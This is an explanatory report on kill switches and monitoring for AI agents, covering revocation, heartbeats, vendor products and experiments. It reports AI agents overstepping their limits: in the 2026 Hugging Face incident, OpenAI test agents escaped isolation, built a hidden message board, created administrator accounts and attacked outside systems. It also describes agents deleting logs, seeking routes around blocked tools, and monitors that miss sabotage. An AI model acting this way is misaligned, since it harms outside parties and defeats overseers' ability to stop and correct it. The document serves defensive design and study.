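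Credentials can cause much longer delays. GDP Labs' *Agent Lifecycle* describes a product in which a revoked agent can no longer delegate, but its existing tokens stay valid until they expire. If tokens last an hour, an agent could keep using one for up to an hour after an administrator revoked it, or for 30 minutes on average if the order came at a random moment. The agent at PocketOS deleted the database in nine seconds. Elastic's *Revoke or delete an OAuth client or connection* describes a faster method, in which existing tokens stop working the next time the system validates them, so the delay depends on how often it does so. The six agencies recommend checking every request against a central policy, and warn that an intruder can exploit an old "allow" decision if the system checks only at startup.

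Revocation is harder still when several companies issue the agent's tokens. NHIMG, a publisher on the security of software identities, notes that the companies' systems may not share a kill switch, so someone has to revoke access in each one separately. Even a single supplier may require several steps. To stop an agent from getting new tokens through Okta, an identity provider, an administrator must disable the agent's record, the application linked to it and the server that authorises it. An administrator who forgot one might wrongly believe that the agent was shut out.

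The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) suggests keeping credentials hidden from the agent, the journalist Graham Turner reports in *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security*. A proxy, a server that passes on the agent's requests, can add the credentials to each one. The agent then has no tokens to copy or hand to a helper, and the stop order can cut off all the credentials at the proxy.

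### Stop commands and heartbeats

If the switch works by sending a stop command, the agent keeps running until the command arrives. A heartbeat signal instead lets the agent run only while messages keep arriving.

Suppose the switch sends the gateway one beat a second. The network loses 1 percent of beats, each independently of the others, and the gateway shuts the agent out after three misses in a row. To stop the agent, the switch stops sending, and shutdown follows about 3 seconds after the last beat. A false trip happens when chance losses remove three beats in a row, which has a probability of 0.01³, or one in a million, for any given three. If p is the chance of losing a beat, the average wait for the first such run is

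(1/p³ − 1) / (1 − p) = 1,010,100 beats, or about 12 days.

One false trip every 12 days might be tolerable for a single agent, but a company with 1,000 agents, each on its own link, would have one about every 17 minutes. Waiting for a fourth miss adds a second to the shutdown and reduces false trips to about one every three years per agent. Alternatively, the switch could send two beats a second and the gateway could wait for six misses. Shutdown would still take about 3 seconds, but false trips would fall to about one every 16,000 years per agent.

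That last figure is far too optimistic for a real network, because losses tend to come in bursts. A router that takes 10 seconds to restart every Sunday will cause a false trip each time under any of these settings. The designer has to measure how long interruptions usually last and set the limit above that, or provide a second link.

A stop command can also get lost, so the switch should repeat it until the gateway confirms receipt. On a working link, a stop command is usually faster than a heartbeat because the first command arrives 99 percent of the time. The two designs differ much more when a component fails.

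| Event | Stop command | Heartbeat |
|---|---|---|
| The link fails | The agent keeps running, and nobody can stop it over that link | The agent stops after about 3 seconds, even if it did nothing wrong |
| The switch itself crashes | The agent keeps running | The agent stops |
| An intruder blocks the messages | The agent keeps running | The agent stops |
| An intruder forges the messages | A harmless agent may stop | A harmful agent may keep running |

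The switch can sign each message with a secret key to prevent forgery. An intruder could still record a genuine beat and send it again later, so each beat also needs a number or time that the gateway checks. The six agencies recommend both signing commands and checking that messages are fresh.

The connection that carries the shutdown signal can fail while the agent's own internet connection still works. If the switch relies on a stop command, the command won't arrive and the agent will keep its full internet access. A heartbeat prevents this if the component that monitors it also controls the agent's internet access, as the gateway does here.

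A designer can use a stop command for speed and a heartbeat as a backup. The gateway could pause the agent when beats go missing, let it resume when they return, and shut it down only after ten minutes without one. The coding agent would then lose a few seconds of work in a brief network fault. This arrangement is less suitable for an agent that keeps a hospital's booking system running, because even a short pause might leave patients waiting.

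Expiring credentials work like a very slow heartbeat signal, because the agent keeps its access only as long as they are renewed. Jim Sherlock of the security company ProCircular recommended them in comments to IT Brew so that agents "don't operate in perpetuity". With five-minute tokens, refusing a renewal would cut the agent off within five minutes. But if the renewal service failed, every agent that depended on it would also be cut off.

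### Keeping the switch out of the agent's reach

A rule such as "stop if you leave this repository" is unreliable if it appears only in the agent's instructions. The agent may ignore it, and Turner reports the NCSC's concern that the rule could also disappear during a long task. A language model can process only a limited amount of text at once, so the software around it may summarize earlier parts of the record and omit an important constraint. The NCSC suggests repeating critical instructions and backing them with technical controls.

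Running the switch as a separate program doesn't help if the agent has permission to change that program. A coding agent with administrator rights on its server could end the program or raise its limits. If the switch's settings are in the repository the agent maintains, it might even delete a limit by mistake, thinking it was an outdated line of code. The six agencies therefore recommend that operators bar agents from changing their own privileges.

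The switch's records need the same protection. The agencies describe an agent that installs security updates and can write to any file. An insider asks it to install an update and clean up the firewall logs. The agent deletes the logs because its permissions allow it, so a monitor that relied on them would have no data to check. The agencies recommend giving agents no write access to logs and requiring a person to approve any request to delete them.

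Companies disagree about how far from the agent the switch should be. CrowdStrike argues that the best place to watch an agent is the device where it runs, because it reasons, plans and runs code there, according to SiliconANGLE's *CrowdStrike launches Falcon Guardian to police AI agents at the endpoint* (2026). But an agent that gained control of the device might also gain control of the monitor. The chip maker Nvidia puts its monitor on a separate processor. The company says a related security product uses such a processor to read selected parts of the main computer's memory directly, without relying on that computer's software. This makes the monitor harder to disable, though it still has to infer what a program is doing from fragments of memory.

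The stop order also needs protection. An intruder with the administrator's password could halt every agent in the company, which would itself be an attack if the agents did essential work.

### Responses short of a shutdown

A switch doesn't have to shut the agent down every time it trips. It can match its response to the danger:

1. Pause. The switch freezes the agent between two commands, keeping its work in memory. Resuming costs little, but helpers and scheduled jobs carry on unless the switch pauses them too.
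2. Withdraw one tool. The agent loses access to the database, for example, but can still edit code.
3. Isolate. The switch cuts the agent's network access and credentials but leaves its process frozen, so that investigators can examine it.
4. Shut down. The switch ends the process, prevents a restart and halts everything else on the list of six.

A switch that can pause an agent can act at a lower probability of harm than one that can only shut it down, because a needless pause costs less. The threshold from the section on triggers is C / (C + H), where C is the cost of a needless response and H is the harm averted. If H is $9,000 and a needless shutdown costs $1,000, the switch should wait until the probability of harm exceeds 10 percent. If a needless pause costs $10 and averts the same harm, the switch can act at about 0.1 percent. But a pause averts the harm only if someone then investigates.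 If staff resume every paused agent without looking, H is close to zero.

Withdrawing a tool can make an agent's behavior worse. Business Today's *Nvidia launches Open Agent Safety Platform to keep AI agents within boundaries* reports that Nvidia had observed agents moving beyond their tasks, and that missing tools and blocked actions were among the causes. A coding agent that loses its database tool may look for another way into the database. The switch should therefore monitor the agent more closely after a mild response, and isolate it if it tries to get around the restriction. Some violations justify skipping the milder steps. If an agent whose task doesn't involve the live database tries to delete it, the switch should block the command and isolate the agent at once.

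The six agencies recommend that an agent's permissions shrink automatically when it behaves unexpectedly, and that unusual patterns trigger alerts or pauses. In uncertain situations, the agent should by default stop and refer the matter to a person. The agencies also suggest a trust score that falls when monitors detect anomalies. The score needs a way to recover, or a few false alarms over several months could disable a useful agent.

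The NCSC is cautious about automating defensive actions that affect live systems. In ITPro's *NCSC talks up agents for cyber defense*, its chief technology officer for architecture, Dave Chismon, advises defenders to automate the lowest-risk actions first and says researchers still need better ways to prove that an action is low-risk. He was discussing AI that defends computer networks, but a company introducing a kill switch faces a similar choice. It could automate pauses first and leave shutdowns to people until it knows how often the pauses were mistaken.

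### Who or what pulls the switch in current products

By late 2026, several companies were selling or had announced kill switches for software agents. Many of these leave the decision to a person.

| Product | What it does | Who or what triggers it |
|---|---|---|
| MuleSoft Agent Kill Switch | Blocks the agent's access to models | A person, usually after an automatic flag |
| CrowdStrike AI Kill Switch | Ends the agent, prevents relaunch and bars it from the company network | An authorised administrator |
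| Okta for AI Agents kill switch | Prevents the agent from obtaining new tokens | An administrator |
| Nvidia Sentry | Quarantines the agent | A breach of the operator's policy |
| Trust3 AI Agent DOS | Stops the agent | A person, or a security score below a set limit |

MuleSoft, part of the software company Salesforce, separates detecting a rogue agent from stopping it. Its documentation, *Detect and Contain Rogue Agents*, describes a policy that monitors an agent's traffic to a model and flags leaks of personal data, attempts to gain extra privileges, and planted instructions. Customers can add their own rules. A person reviews each flag and either clears it or quarantines the agent; quarantine is never automatic. By default, the detector waits an hour before it repeats an alert about the same agent and the same kind of problem. If staff cleared a flag at 9:00 and the agent did the same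 thing again at 9:10, they might get no new alert until 10:00.

MuleSoft's product announcement describes stops that cover one request, one session, one agent or, in an emergency, everything belonging to a customer. It also claims that a quarantined agent can't get through any of the customer's model proxies (the servers that connect agents to models). The documentation describes a more limited block, on the proxies where the customer has applied the kill switch policy. Customers have to repeat the setup for each proxy they want to protect, so an agent could still get through one they forgot. The feature also works only on gateways that customers manage themselves.

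MuleSoft promises that one click returns a quarantined agent to its exact previous state, so that a mistaken stop loses only seconds. Operators can therefore reasonably stop an agent on suspicion, but restoring it can't recall a message it has already sent, and a customer waiting for its answer may have left. In MuleSoft's opening example, an agent goes wrong on a Saturday afternoon. A switch that a person must trigger won't contain that agent quickly unless somebody is on duty.

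After the Hugging Face breach, a CrowdStrike representative said the company had no kill switch for rogue agents, at least not in the form customers might expect, SiliconANGLE reported. The company later announced one "with a human in control" at its European conference (CrowdStrike, 2026). According to TechRadar, the switch works at the gateway for now, and control on the device itself is due to follow soon. Falcon Guardian, the wider CrowdStrike product that contains the switch, also shuts down agents that a company's security team hasn't approved. This is a simple boundary trigger, but it covers only which agents may run, not what an approved agent does.

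TechRadar reports that the switch in Trust3 AI's product trips automatically when an agent's security score drops below a preset limit. This prevents harm only if the score drops before a harmful action takes effect.

Nvidia's Sentry, launched on 28 September, comes closest to an automatic kill switch for a permitted area. It is one of two layers in Nvidia's Open Agent Safety Platform, according to Gulf News' *Nvidia builds hardware ‘kill switch’ to stop AI agents that go rogue*. The other layer, a free program called OpenShell, runs each agent in an isolated environment where it can use only the files, tools, credentials and networks that the operator has allowed. Sentry monitors agents from a separate processor, the BlueField-4. Nvidia claims that if an agent tries to cross its software boundary, Sentry can quarantine it within milliseconds. Because the hardware is separate, Sentry should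 keep working even if the agent takes over the main computer, according to Hardwareluxx's *NVIDIA überwacht NVIDIA*.

The faster a shutdown takes effect, the fewer requests an agent can make first. An agent making 1,000 requests a second would make about five in 5 milliseconds, but 600,000 in the ten minutes a person might take to review a flag. Sentry can also inspect requests, so it may be able to block some before they take effect. But operators write the policies, and a policy as loose as the permissions at PocketOS would not stop a deletion. Hardwareluxx considers it an open question whether Sentry can reliably recognise all unwanted behaviour.

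These claims about speed and coverage come from the companies selling the products, so a buyer shouldn't treat them as test results. An independent test would count false and missed trips and measure how long it took every helper, token and queued instruction to stop, not just the main process. Outside testing has been useful for a related safeguard. The research nonprofit METR spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's system for monitoring its AI models and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities, according to Axios, and Anthropic has patched some of them.

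Customers can do part of this testing themselves. MuleSoft advises them to decide in advance what a soft stop and a hard stop mean for each critical agent, and to practise stopping and restoring an agent that isn't doing live work. A practice run with helpers and a dummy payment would test more of the chain than stopping an idle agent.

### What security agencies advise

The NCSC published interim advice on 20 August 2026, after several incidents in which AI agents took unauthorised actions. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* reports that the agency is writing formal guidance to replace it. Turner quotes the NCSC's central demand on shutdown, that operators should always be able to "pull the plug" and halt an agent's activity immediately. The NCSC adds that stopping the AI process may not be enough, and that operators may also need to restrict network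 access quickly and interrupt the agent's communication with the model.

Most of the advice covers preparations that make such a stop easier. The NCSC describes four levels of network restriction, ranging from unrestricted access to no outside connection. At the strictest level, the model runs on local equipment, so a stop order has to reach far fewer places and the agent can't send instructions to outside companies. But the agent can then use only the tools and information that someone downloaded in advance.

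The NCSC also suggests running early experiments during office hours, when staff can watch, and extending them to nights and weekends once the controls have proved effective. Operators should make it easy for outsiders to identify their agents, for example through the network address an agent uses. Someone outside the company may be the first to notice a problem, and their complaint can only lead to a shutdown if it reaches the agent's owner.

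In the same month, the NCSC's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, warned that relying only on detection after an incident would not be enough. Prevention is also the main theme of the joint guidance from May, which advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad access. An organisation that followed this advice would need its kill switch less often, and would suffer less damage if the switch failed to trigger.

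Someone also needs clear authority to use the switch. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use* reports earlier NCSC advice that organisations should decide, before deploying an agent, who can stop it. IT Brew raises the same question for agents built into business software, where both the vendor and the customer's head of technology might claim the authority. If each assumes the other will act, the agent keeps running. An automatic trigger avoids this problem, but people still have to agree on its settings and who may restart the agent.

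### Chips that run only with a licence

Every switch so far works only on agents whose operators have installed it. In 2024, the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, proposed building one into the hardware. Axios reports that under this plan, advanced AI chips would need a valid licence to run. Without one, the chips would stop, and any AI system running on them would lose its computing power.

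A licence that needs regular renewal is another heartbeat, but it stops the whole chip if it isn't renewed. If licences lasted 30 days and the authority refused a renewal, the chip could run for up to 30 more days. Much shorter licences would stop it sooner but make any fault in the licensing service more disruptive. Because an expired licence would also stop unrelated programs on the chip, it is a poor response to one misbehaving coding agent. It would be more useful if a system had escaped its operator's other controls, or if the operator refused to stop the system.

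Axios still described the licensed chip as a proposal after the Hugging Face breach. Versions of the technology already exist, but the think tank says they would need hardening against sophisticated attempts to bypass them. It also suggests that countries with access to advanced chips coordinate so that all such chips include the mechanism. Otherwise, a dangerous system could keep running on chips without it. Even with full agreement, chips already in use would lack the mechanism until their owners replaced or modified them.

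## Experiments on automatic stops for software agents

Researchers have tested several ways of stopping software agents, usually by giving an agent hundreds of tasks with and without a safeguard. Some safeguards shut the agent down, while others block a single action or suggest a safer one.

### Halting an agent that someone else runs

A website owner may want to stop an agent that is collecting personal data from the site, but can't shut down a program on someone else's computer. *Can We Stop Malicious AI?* distinguishes internal from external switches. An internal switch changes the agent's training, its standing instructions or the software that runs the model, so only someone with access to the model can install it. An external switch acts through the agent's surroundings, such as the web pages it reads.

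The paper's benchmark, KILLBENCH, tests one type of external switch: text on a web page meant to make the agent halt. Unlike a gateway that cuts off an agent's network access, the text has no mechanism to force a stop, so an agent that reads it may either stop or carry on.

The current version of KILLBENCH has 550 harmful requests in eight categories, including harassment, misinformation and the collection of personal data. It also has 250 ordinary web tasks. The researchers put the text on the second page each agent visited, so every agent that hadn't already refused the request would read it. They tested agents built on four widely used models and on one model without its safety training. In one set-up, the agents also had instructions to ignore any text that told them to halt.

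| Text on the page | Harmful runs halted, average over all agents | Harmful runs halted, GPT-5.2 | Ordinary tasks completed, GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 78.7% |
| Text chosen by a learning algorithm | 47.1% | 50.0% | 22.0% |
| Direct command | 46.3% | 52.9% | 0.8% |
| Legal warning | 22.6% | 31.9% | 1.6% |
| Computer-optimised string of characters | 3.7% | 6.1% | 48.4% |

The table counts only agents that halted as soon as they read the text. The averages over all agents leave out runs in which the agent refused the request before reading the text. The GPT-5.2 figures include those runs, so they understate the text's effect on agents that read it. Each result comes from a single run, so the small gap between the top two texts is weak evidence that one works better than the other.

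The highest halt rate was 98 percent, for the learned text on an agent that used Grok-4.3 and could also read images. But the same text halted only 16.4 percent of the agents with instructions to ignore it. The average rate also varied by model, from 46.2 percent for GPT-5.2 to 8.9 percent for Gemma 4. The website owner controls neither the model nor its instructions, and the operator of a malicious agent has an incentive to choose ones that resist the text.

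All four texts also disrupted ordinary work. Suppose 1,000 agents visit a site with one task each, and 10 of them are malicious. At the GPT-5.2 rates, the learned text would halt about five malicious agents, and the 990 ordinary agents would complete about 560 fewer tasks. *Can We Stop Malicious AI?* suggests putting the text only on pages where harm is likely, such as those for payments or bulk downloads. Fewer ordinary agents would then read it, but it would still halt many of those that did.

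Outside the benchmark, an agent might never visit the page with the text, or its software might remove the text before the model reads it. The method also relies on the same weakness that intruders exploit when they plant instructions in web pages, so training a model to ignore planted instructions may make it harder to halt this way. If a website owner can recognise the agent, refusing its requests is more dependable.

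### Checking each action against written rules

An agent's operator can place a program between the model and its tools that checks every proposed action against written rules and blocks any that break them. This approach comes from shielding, which Mohammed Alshiekh and colleagues proposed for reinforcement learning in 2018. A shield checks a learning agent's actions against a formal specification and corrects any that would violate it.

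Rules that appear only in the agent's instructions are much weaker. *CoSec* (2026) added the same safety instruction to two agent programs, OpenClaw and Hermes, both running the model DeepSeek 4.1 Flash. Across 208 scenarios about protecting information in shared spaces, the violation rate fell from 83 to 59 percent with OpenClaw but stayed at 96 percent with Hermes. Some Hermes agents refused at first but complied after repeated requests.

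*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) presents a simple language for writing enforceable rules. Each rule names an event, a condition to check and a response. For example, before a bank transfer, the program might check whether the recipient is a family member and, if not, ask the user to confirm. Other responses are to stop the agent, run a predefined action or have the model reconsider. Checking a rule takes only milliseconds.

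In one test, researchers gave a coding agent 750 risky instructions. The agent tried to run code in 422 cases, and the rules flagged 333 of these programs. The researchers inspected the flagged programs and judged 58 harmless, so about 17 percent of the alarms were false. The paper reports that the rules caught over 90 percent of unsafe code, although 333 is only 79 percent of 422. The figures are consistent if one excludes two categories in which the agent's code lacked the flaw the instruction had asked for. Most of the other misses were programs that could leak secrets indirectly, for instance through how long they take to run.

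In another test, a robot arm did household tasks. Without the rules, it completed up to 79 percent of the hazardous tasks in any one category. With them, it completed none in any of the ten categories, but its success rate on safe tasks fell from 58.6 to 54.3 percent. One rule stopped the robot from pouring water onto anything that wasn't on a list of things that may get wet. This protects a laptop, but would also stop the robot from watering a plant that nobody had listed.

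Wang and colleagues wrote these rules from descriptions of the risks in the test, so the results don't show how well the rules would handle a danger nobody had described. They also had OpenAI's o1 model write rules from a few examples. The model's rules for the robot caught 71 percent of hazards, and about 96 percent of their interventions were correct.

In *LEANGUARD*, Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) wrote their rules in Lean 4, a programming language that can also check mathematical proofs. Their guard allows an action only if at least one rule permits it, every requirement holds, no prohibition applies and no necessary information is missing. A requirement can refer to earlier events. For example, the agent may have to look up an order before changing it. They proved that the guard's decisions always match the written policy. The proof doesn't show that the policy is good, and the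 guard protects the system only if it has correct information and checks every consequential action.

The guard therefore takes its facts from the company's own records. If an intruder plants a note claiming that a customer has approved a payment, the guard ignores it. A guard that relies on the agent for facts is easier to mislead. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026) describes a guard that requires the agent to supply a customer's identity with each ticket cancellation and checks that it matches the ticket's owner. A confused agent could pass the check by supplying the owner's identity instead of that of the person it is serving.

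Sankar and colleagues tested their guard on customer-service tasks with five Qwen models of different sizes. The number of forbidden actions that changed records fell from at least 33 without the guard to zero with it. Task success fell from 72.7 to 68.9 percent when the guard only refused an action, and to 70.9 percent when it also explained why. Each task ran once in each condition with a simulated customer, so chance could account for these small differences in task success.

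The rules covered only the part of the companies' policies that a program could check. An AI judge still found violations in about 6 percent of guarded conversations, compared with 9.7 percent of unguarded ones. The judge was one of the models in the test and could make mistakes, so these figures are approximate.

In a second test, the permitted area was too small because the agents could read customers' records but couldn't change anything. The success rate of attacks that directly gave the agent harmful instructions fell from 57.9 to 5.9 percent, but success on ordinary tasks also fell, from 53.1 to 12.5 percent. Telecom tasks were unaffected because they didn't require any changes.

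The guard also blocked calls to tools whose effects it couldn't predict, such as general operating-system commands. These made up 13 percent of the calls it stopped. Coding agents use such commands constantly, so an operator would have to allow some of them without a reliable prediction or run them in an isolated copy of the system first.

### Stopping, blocking and redirecting

A rule can detect a violation without determining what should happen next. *Environment Steering* (Summers, Raghunath and colleagues, 2026) compared three responses to violations, using the same rules and model, Qwen3 235B. It tested them on AgentDyn, a benchmark of shopping, programming and everyday tasks in which the agent encounters planted instructions while it works.

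| Response to a violation | Change in task success | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| End the whole run | −36.2 points | About 0% |
| Block the action with a general message | −10.5 points | About 0% |
| Block the action, explain the violation and point to safe information | +6.5 points | About 0% |

In one shopping task, a user wants to reorder a shirt. The agent opens an email to get a verification code and finds an instruction to buy another product. When it tries to buy that product, the guard blocks the purchase and tells the agent to choose the shirt from the order history. The agent can then finish the task, whereas shutting it down would leave the user without the shirt.

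The 6.5-point gain may come partly from the hints, because a message that tells the agent where to find the right product helps with the task as well as with safety. An AI model wrote most of the rules and messages after reading the user's request, and an operator might not be able to prepare such specific advice for every job.

Stopping also loses so much work partly because attacks are common in the benchmark. The shopping section combines each of 20 tasks with nine different attacks, so an agent that is fooled by them will often trigger a switch. If only one task in 100 contained an attack, stopping would lose far less work on average, provided the agent rarely broke rules by accident.

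But accidental violations may be common too. In the customer-service test, the LEANGUARD rules blocked 1,702 calls across the two guarded conditions. Many were mistakes, such as using a tool that belonged to the customer or acting before checking who the customer was. Without the guard, only about 33 forbidden calls changed records. A switch that shut the agent down at every blocked call would probably have ended many conversations in which nothing harmful was about to happen.

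In the same test, four of the five models completed more tasks when the guard explained its refusals, but the largest model's success rate fell from 75.9 to 71.2 percent. Sankar and colleagues also tried having software find the safe alternative. Suppose an agent has spent 60 units of a budget of 100 and tries to spend another 70. If the task allows a smaller amount, the software can change the 70 to 40 and prove that the new action obeys the rules. It found such a repair for 88 of 252 refusals caused by a wrong value, typically in 2 milliseconds. The researchers tested this only on recorded refusals, so they don't know whether the agents would have finished their tasks.

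Offering an alternative also worked better in Check Point's own trials. The comparison by Summers and colleagues is better evidence, because ETN's report of Check Point's trials doesn't include the success rates, the models tested or the number of trials.

Stopping has an advantage that these averages don't capture. Suppose a guard misses 5 percent of harmful attempts, each independently of the others, and an agent is determined enough to try 20 times. If the guard only blocks the attempts it detects, the chance that at least one gets through is

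1 − 0.95^20 = about 64 percent.

If the monitor shuts the agent down at the first detection, harm occurs only if it misses the first attempt, a 5 percent chance. An agent that made an honest mistake and will correct it after one explanation doesn't pose the risk of trying again until an attempt goes undetected. The best response therefore depends on how likely the agent is to keep trying and how much damage one missed attempt could do.

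*GuardianAgentBench* (2026) describes a compromise in which the guard gives corrective feedback and lets the agent try again a limited number of times. If the agent still breaks the rule, the guard blocks the action permanently and alerts a person. A designer could turn this into an automatic kill switch by having the guard also shut the agent down at that point.

Detailed feedback could also help a malicious agent find a gap in the rules. The guard in *StepGuard* (2026) blocks unsafe actions without giving reasons and prompts the agent to reconsider. This keeps the details of the trigger hidden, but may make it harder for an agent to correct an honest mistake.

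### How monitors make mistakes

When a rule is too hard to write down, a designer can use an AI model as the monitor. *OSGuard* (2026) describes a monitor for agents that operate a computer through its screen. The monitor reads the user's original instruction, the current screen and the proposed action, then classifies the action as allowed, unsafe or unrelated to the task. The "unrelated" category covers actions that don't look dangerous, such as opening a colleague's calendar while formatting a document.

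*StepGuard* found that about a quarter of its monitor's false alarms, 79 cases, came from agents that had met something suspicious and handled it safely. The monitor tended to react to a sensitive tool or a suspicious message without properly accounting for whether the user had authorised the action. An agent that correctly reports a fraudulent email might therefore trigger the kill switch.

Failing to recognise malicious intent accounted for 19.8 percent of the harmful cases the monitor missed, the largest share. Misunderstanding what a tool does, misjudging permissions or privacy, and failing to follow a risk across several steps each accounted for 17.5 percent. These figures are shares of the missed cases, so they don't show how often the monitor misses harm. They suggest that a monitor needs to see the user's permissions and the earlier steps as well as the proposed action.

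Monitors can also miss deliberate sabotage. Axios reports that in Anthropic's tests, its monitoring for Claude Opus 4.6 missed half of 40 simulated attacks in all ten trials.

Harm is also much rarer in ordinary work than in tests, so a smaller share of interventions would be correct (the base-rate problem). In tests of the robot rules that o1 wrote, about 96 percent of interventions were correct. If half of the test tasks were hazardous, this figure and the 71 percent detection rate imply a false-alarm rate of about 3.3 percent on safe tasks. With the same rates, if only one task in 1,000 were hazardous, about 2 percent of interventions would be correct.

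### From test tasks to ordinary work

The test tasks are simpler than many real jobs. Summers and colleagues point out that current benchmarks often score safety from a tool's inputs and outputs and rarely examine what happens inside the tool. Most also concern single actions, so they don't test whether a guard would notice a harmful plan made of harmless-looking steps.

Attackers in a benchmark also don't adapt as real ones would. Summers and colleagues used only one style of attack on AgentDyn. Even if none of 560 independent attacks succeeded, the true success rate could be as high as 0.5 percent, at the 95 percent confidence level. At that rate, a company whose agents met 10,000 similar attacks a year would suffer about 50 successful ones. The uncertainty is actually larger because many test cases share tasks and wording, so they aren't independent.

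Some tests are much smaller. Summers and colleagues used only ten tasks from one benchmark, WildClawBench, so a single task could change the result by 10 percentage points. Many experiments also ran each task only once. An agent may act differently on another run, especially in a long task where early choices affect later steps. Repeating each task several times would show how much of the measured difference comes from the safeguard.

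An agent that recognises a test may also behave differently than it would in real use. This matters most for KILLBENCH, where the model decides whether to halt. A rule that blocks a forbidden command works the same way whether or not the agent recognises the test, but recognising it could affect how often the agent tries the command and whether it looks for another route after being blocked.

Operators could learn more by running a monitor on real work without letting it stop anything. To show with 95 percent confidence that its false-alarm rate is below 1 in 100,000, they would need about 300,000 independent harmless actions with no false alarms. A busy group of agents might produce that many actions in a day, and staff would only have to check the alarms.

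Missed harm takes more work to measure, because staff would have to check actions that raised no alarm. If one action in 100,000 is harmful and the monitor catches 90 percent of these, staff would have to read about a million unflagged actions to find one miss. Planting harmful actions in a realistic copy of the workplace takes less work, but the result then depends on whether the testers thought of the right ones.

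## The 2026 incidents and the shutdown powers proposed after them

In July 2026, AI agents under test at two organisations acted against outside people and companies, and it took days for anyone to notice and stop them. Nobody had staged these actions to test a monitor, so the incidents provide evidence about detection that planned experiments can't.

The larger incident was the breach of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and the technical report published with it give dates and often exact times, so readers can work out when an automatic kill switch might have acted.

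### From the first signs to the stop

Most of the activity came from agents running a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. They were taking a test called ExploitGym, in which an agent has to find and exploit a flaw in a piece of software. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access, but they got past their isolation. These were the main events, with times in UTC:

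- 12 May: During a training run, an agent leaves a note asking other agents for a missing file. Agents gradually turn such notes into a message board.
- 26 May: Agents reach the internet without permission. Around this time, an internal team notices both the messages and the internet access, but the leaders who handle security incidents in July don't know how significant they are.
- 27 June: A monitoring tool raises an alarm about scanning inside the research network. Staff trace it to an ExploitGym run, and those on call advise that the run doesn't need to stop.
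- 5 July: The agents' activity has knocked out an internal service. OpenAI opens a security incident, takes the service offline and revokes the agents' credentials.
- 7 July: Cybersecurity tests resume. Agents are back on the internet just after midnight.
- 11 July: Agents obtain confidential data from Hugging Face's live systems at 04:38. The intrusion continues until 13 July.
- 19 July: Another alarm sounds at OpenAI at 12:03. Staff begin stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37, and connect the activity to Hugging Face the next day.

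Hugging Face had caught and contained the attack without knowing whose agents were responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Containment took two days from detection, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*. But Hugging Face could only lock the agents out of its own systems. They kept running until 19 July, turning to OpenAI's internal networks. The attack on Hugging Face had begun on a Saturday, and Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that a severe signal now pages a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

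OpenAI staff had to do more than end the test runs. In the first hours of 20 July, they also ended six groups of programs the agents had started, removed 22 administrator accounts the agents had created, and disabled 311 file stores the agents had used for messages. By 23 July, staff had reported that all work involving the research model's family had been shut down, but on 29 July they found another version still running. Finding it took ten days from the first stop, even though every copy was on OpenAI's own equipment.

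### When each trigger could have acted

People made all of these decisions to stop or continue. The dates in the table are therefore inferences, based on OpenAI's timeline, about when an automatic switch could have acted. The last column gives the time before 04:38 on 11 July.

| Trigger | Earliest date it could have acted | Time before the breach |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted area: any internet access | 26 May, and again on 8 July | 45 days, then 3 days |
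| Unusual behaviour: scanning the network | 27 June | About 2 weeks |
| Harm to OpenAI's own systems | 4 July | 6 days |
| Harm to an outside company | 9 July at best | Less than 2 days |

The permitted-area trigger works best, because the rule against internet access was clear and the agents broke it long before they hurt anyone outside. But the switch would have needed to detect every route out of the test environment. If it had monitored only the agents' direct connections, it might have detected nothing. The choice of boundary also matters. A rule against communicating with other agents would have caught the agents' first messages, on 12 May, but a list of permitted accounts and addresses would not have, because the agents had permission to use the service and credentials involved.

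If the switch had tripped on 26 May, it would have stopped a training run separate from the July test, but that might still have been the most useful trip of all. The model behind most of the breach was in training while the message board and internet access were available, and OpenAI later found that serious unauthorised communication rose sharply during one of the training runs that contributed to that model. If the switch had stopped those runs and staff had closed the routes, the model would have had fewer chances to learn that this behaviour worked.

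A trigger for unusual behaviour is especially hard to use in a hacking test, because scanning a network may be what the tester wants. A switch that tripped on every scan could make the test impossible to run. OpenAI doesn't explain why its staff let the run continue on 27 June, but the alarm was correct, and an automatic stop at that point would have come two weeks before the breach.

Whether a harm trigger would have acted in time depends on whose harm it measured. The outage on 4 July harmed OpenAI, and a switch could have measured it easily. On 9 July, agents took control of an application that another company's customer was running on a cloud platform. A switch at OpenAI would have had no sensors there or at Hugging Face, so it could have acted only by inferring the damage from outgoing requests or after someone outside complained.

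Simpler limits might also have helped. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, and 93 percent of the tasks discussed on the message board came from that group. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as one that had been solved. Agents with more reasoning effort available were also more likely to use the board. A limit on effort would have stopped some of them earlier, but the test was meant to measure what a model can do with plenty of it.

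Many agents kept attacking Hugging Face days after they had found the correct answer to their task, because they wrongly believed that the grader also checked how they had found it. In principle, a switch could have searched each agent's records for the answer and ended the run when it appeared, with very little disruption to the test.

No trigger would have been enough if people had restarted the agents too soon. OpenAI intervened on 5 July, more than five days before the breach, and fixed the weaknesses it had found. The tests resumed on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet within about a day. A latched switch would have kept the tests off until someone met a release condition, but that condition would have needed to include finding out how the agents had been communicating.

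### OpenAI's claim about its monitor

Before the breach, OpenAI used AI monitors to read the written reasoning, or chain of thought, of agents doing much of its other work, but it did not run them on these tests. OpenAI claims the system it had deployed by late August would have caught the initial activity and paged security staff more than a day before the breach.

This is plausible, since the agents often wrote openly about what they were doing. One wrote that an attack on Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized" and went ahead with it. But OpenAI also reports that it used what it learned from the incident to improve its monitoring, and a monitor adjusted to recognise a known incident will probably do better on that incident than on the next one. The company gives no false-alarm rate, so outsiders can't tell how often the same monitor would have paged staff about harmless runs. Staff also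 have to respond correctly when they are paged, and they did not on 27 June.

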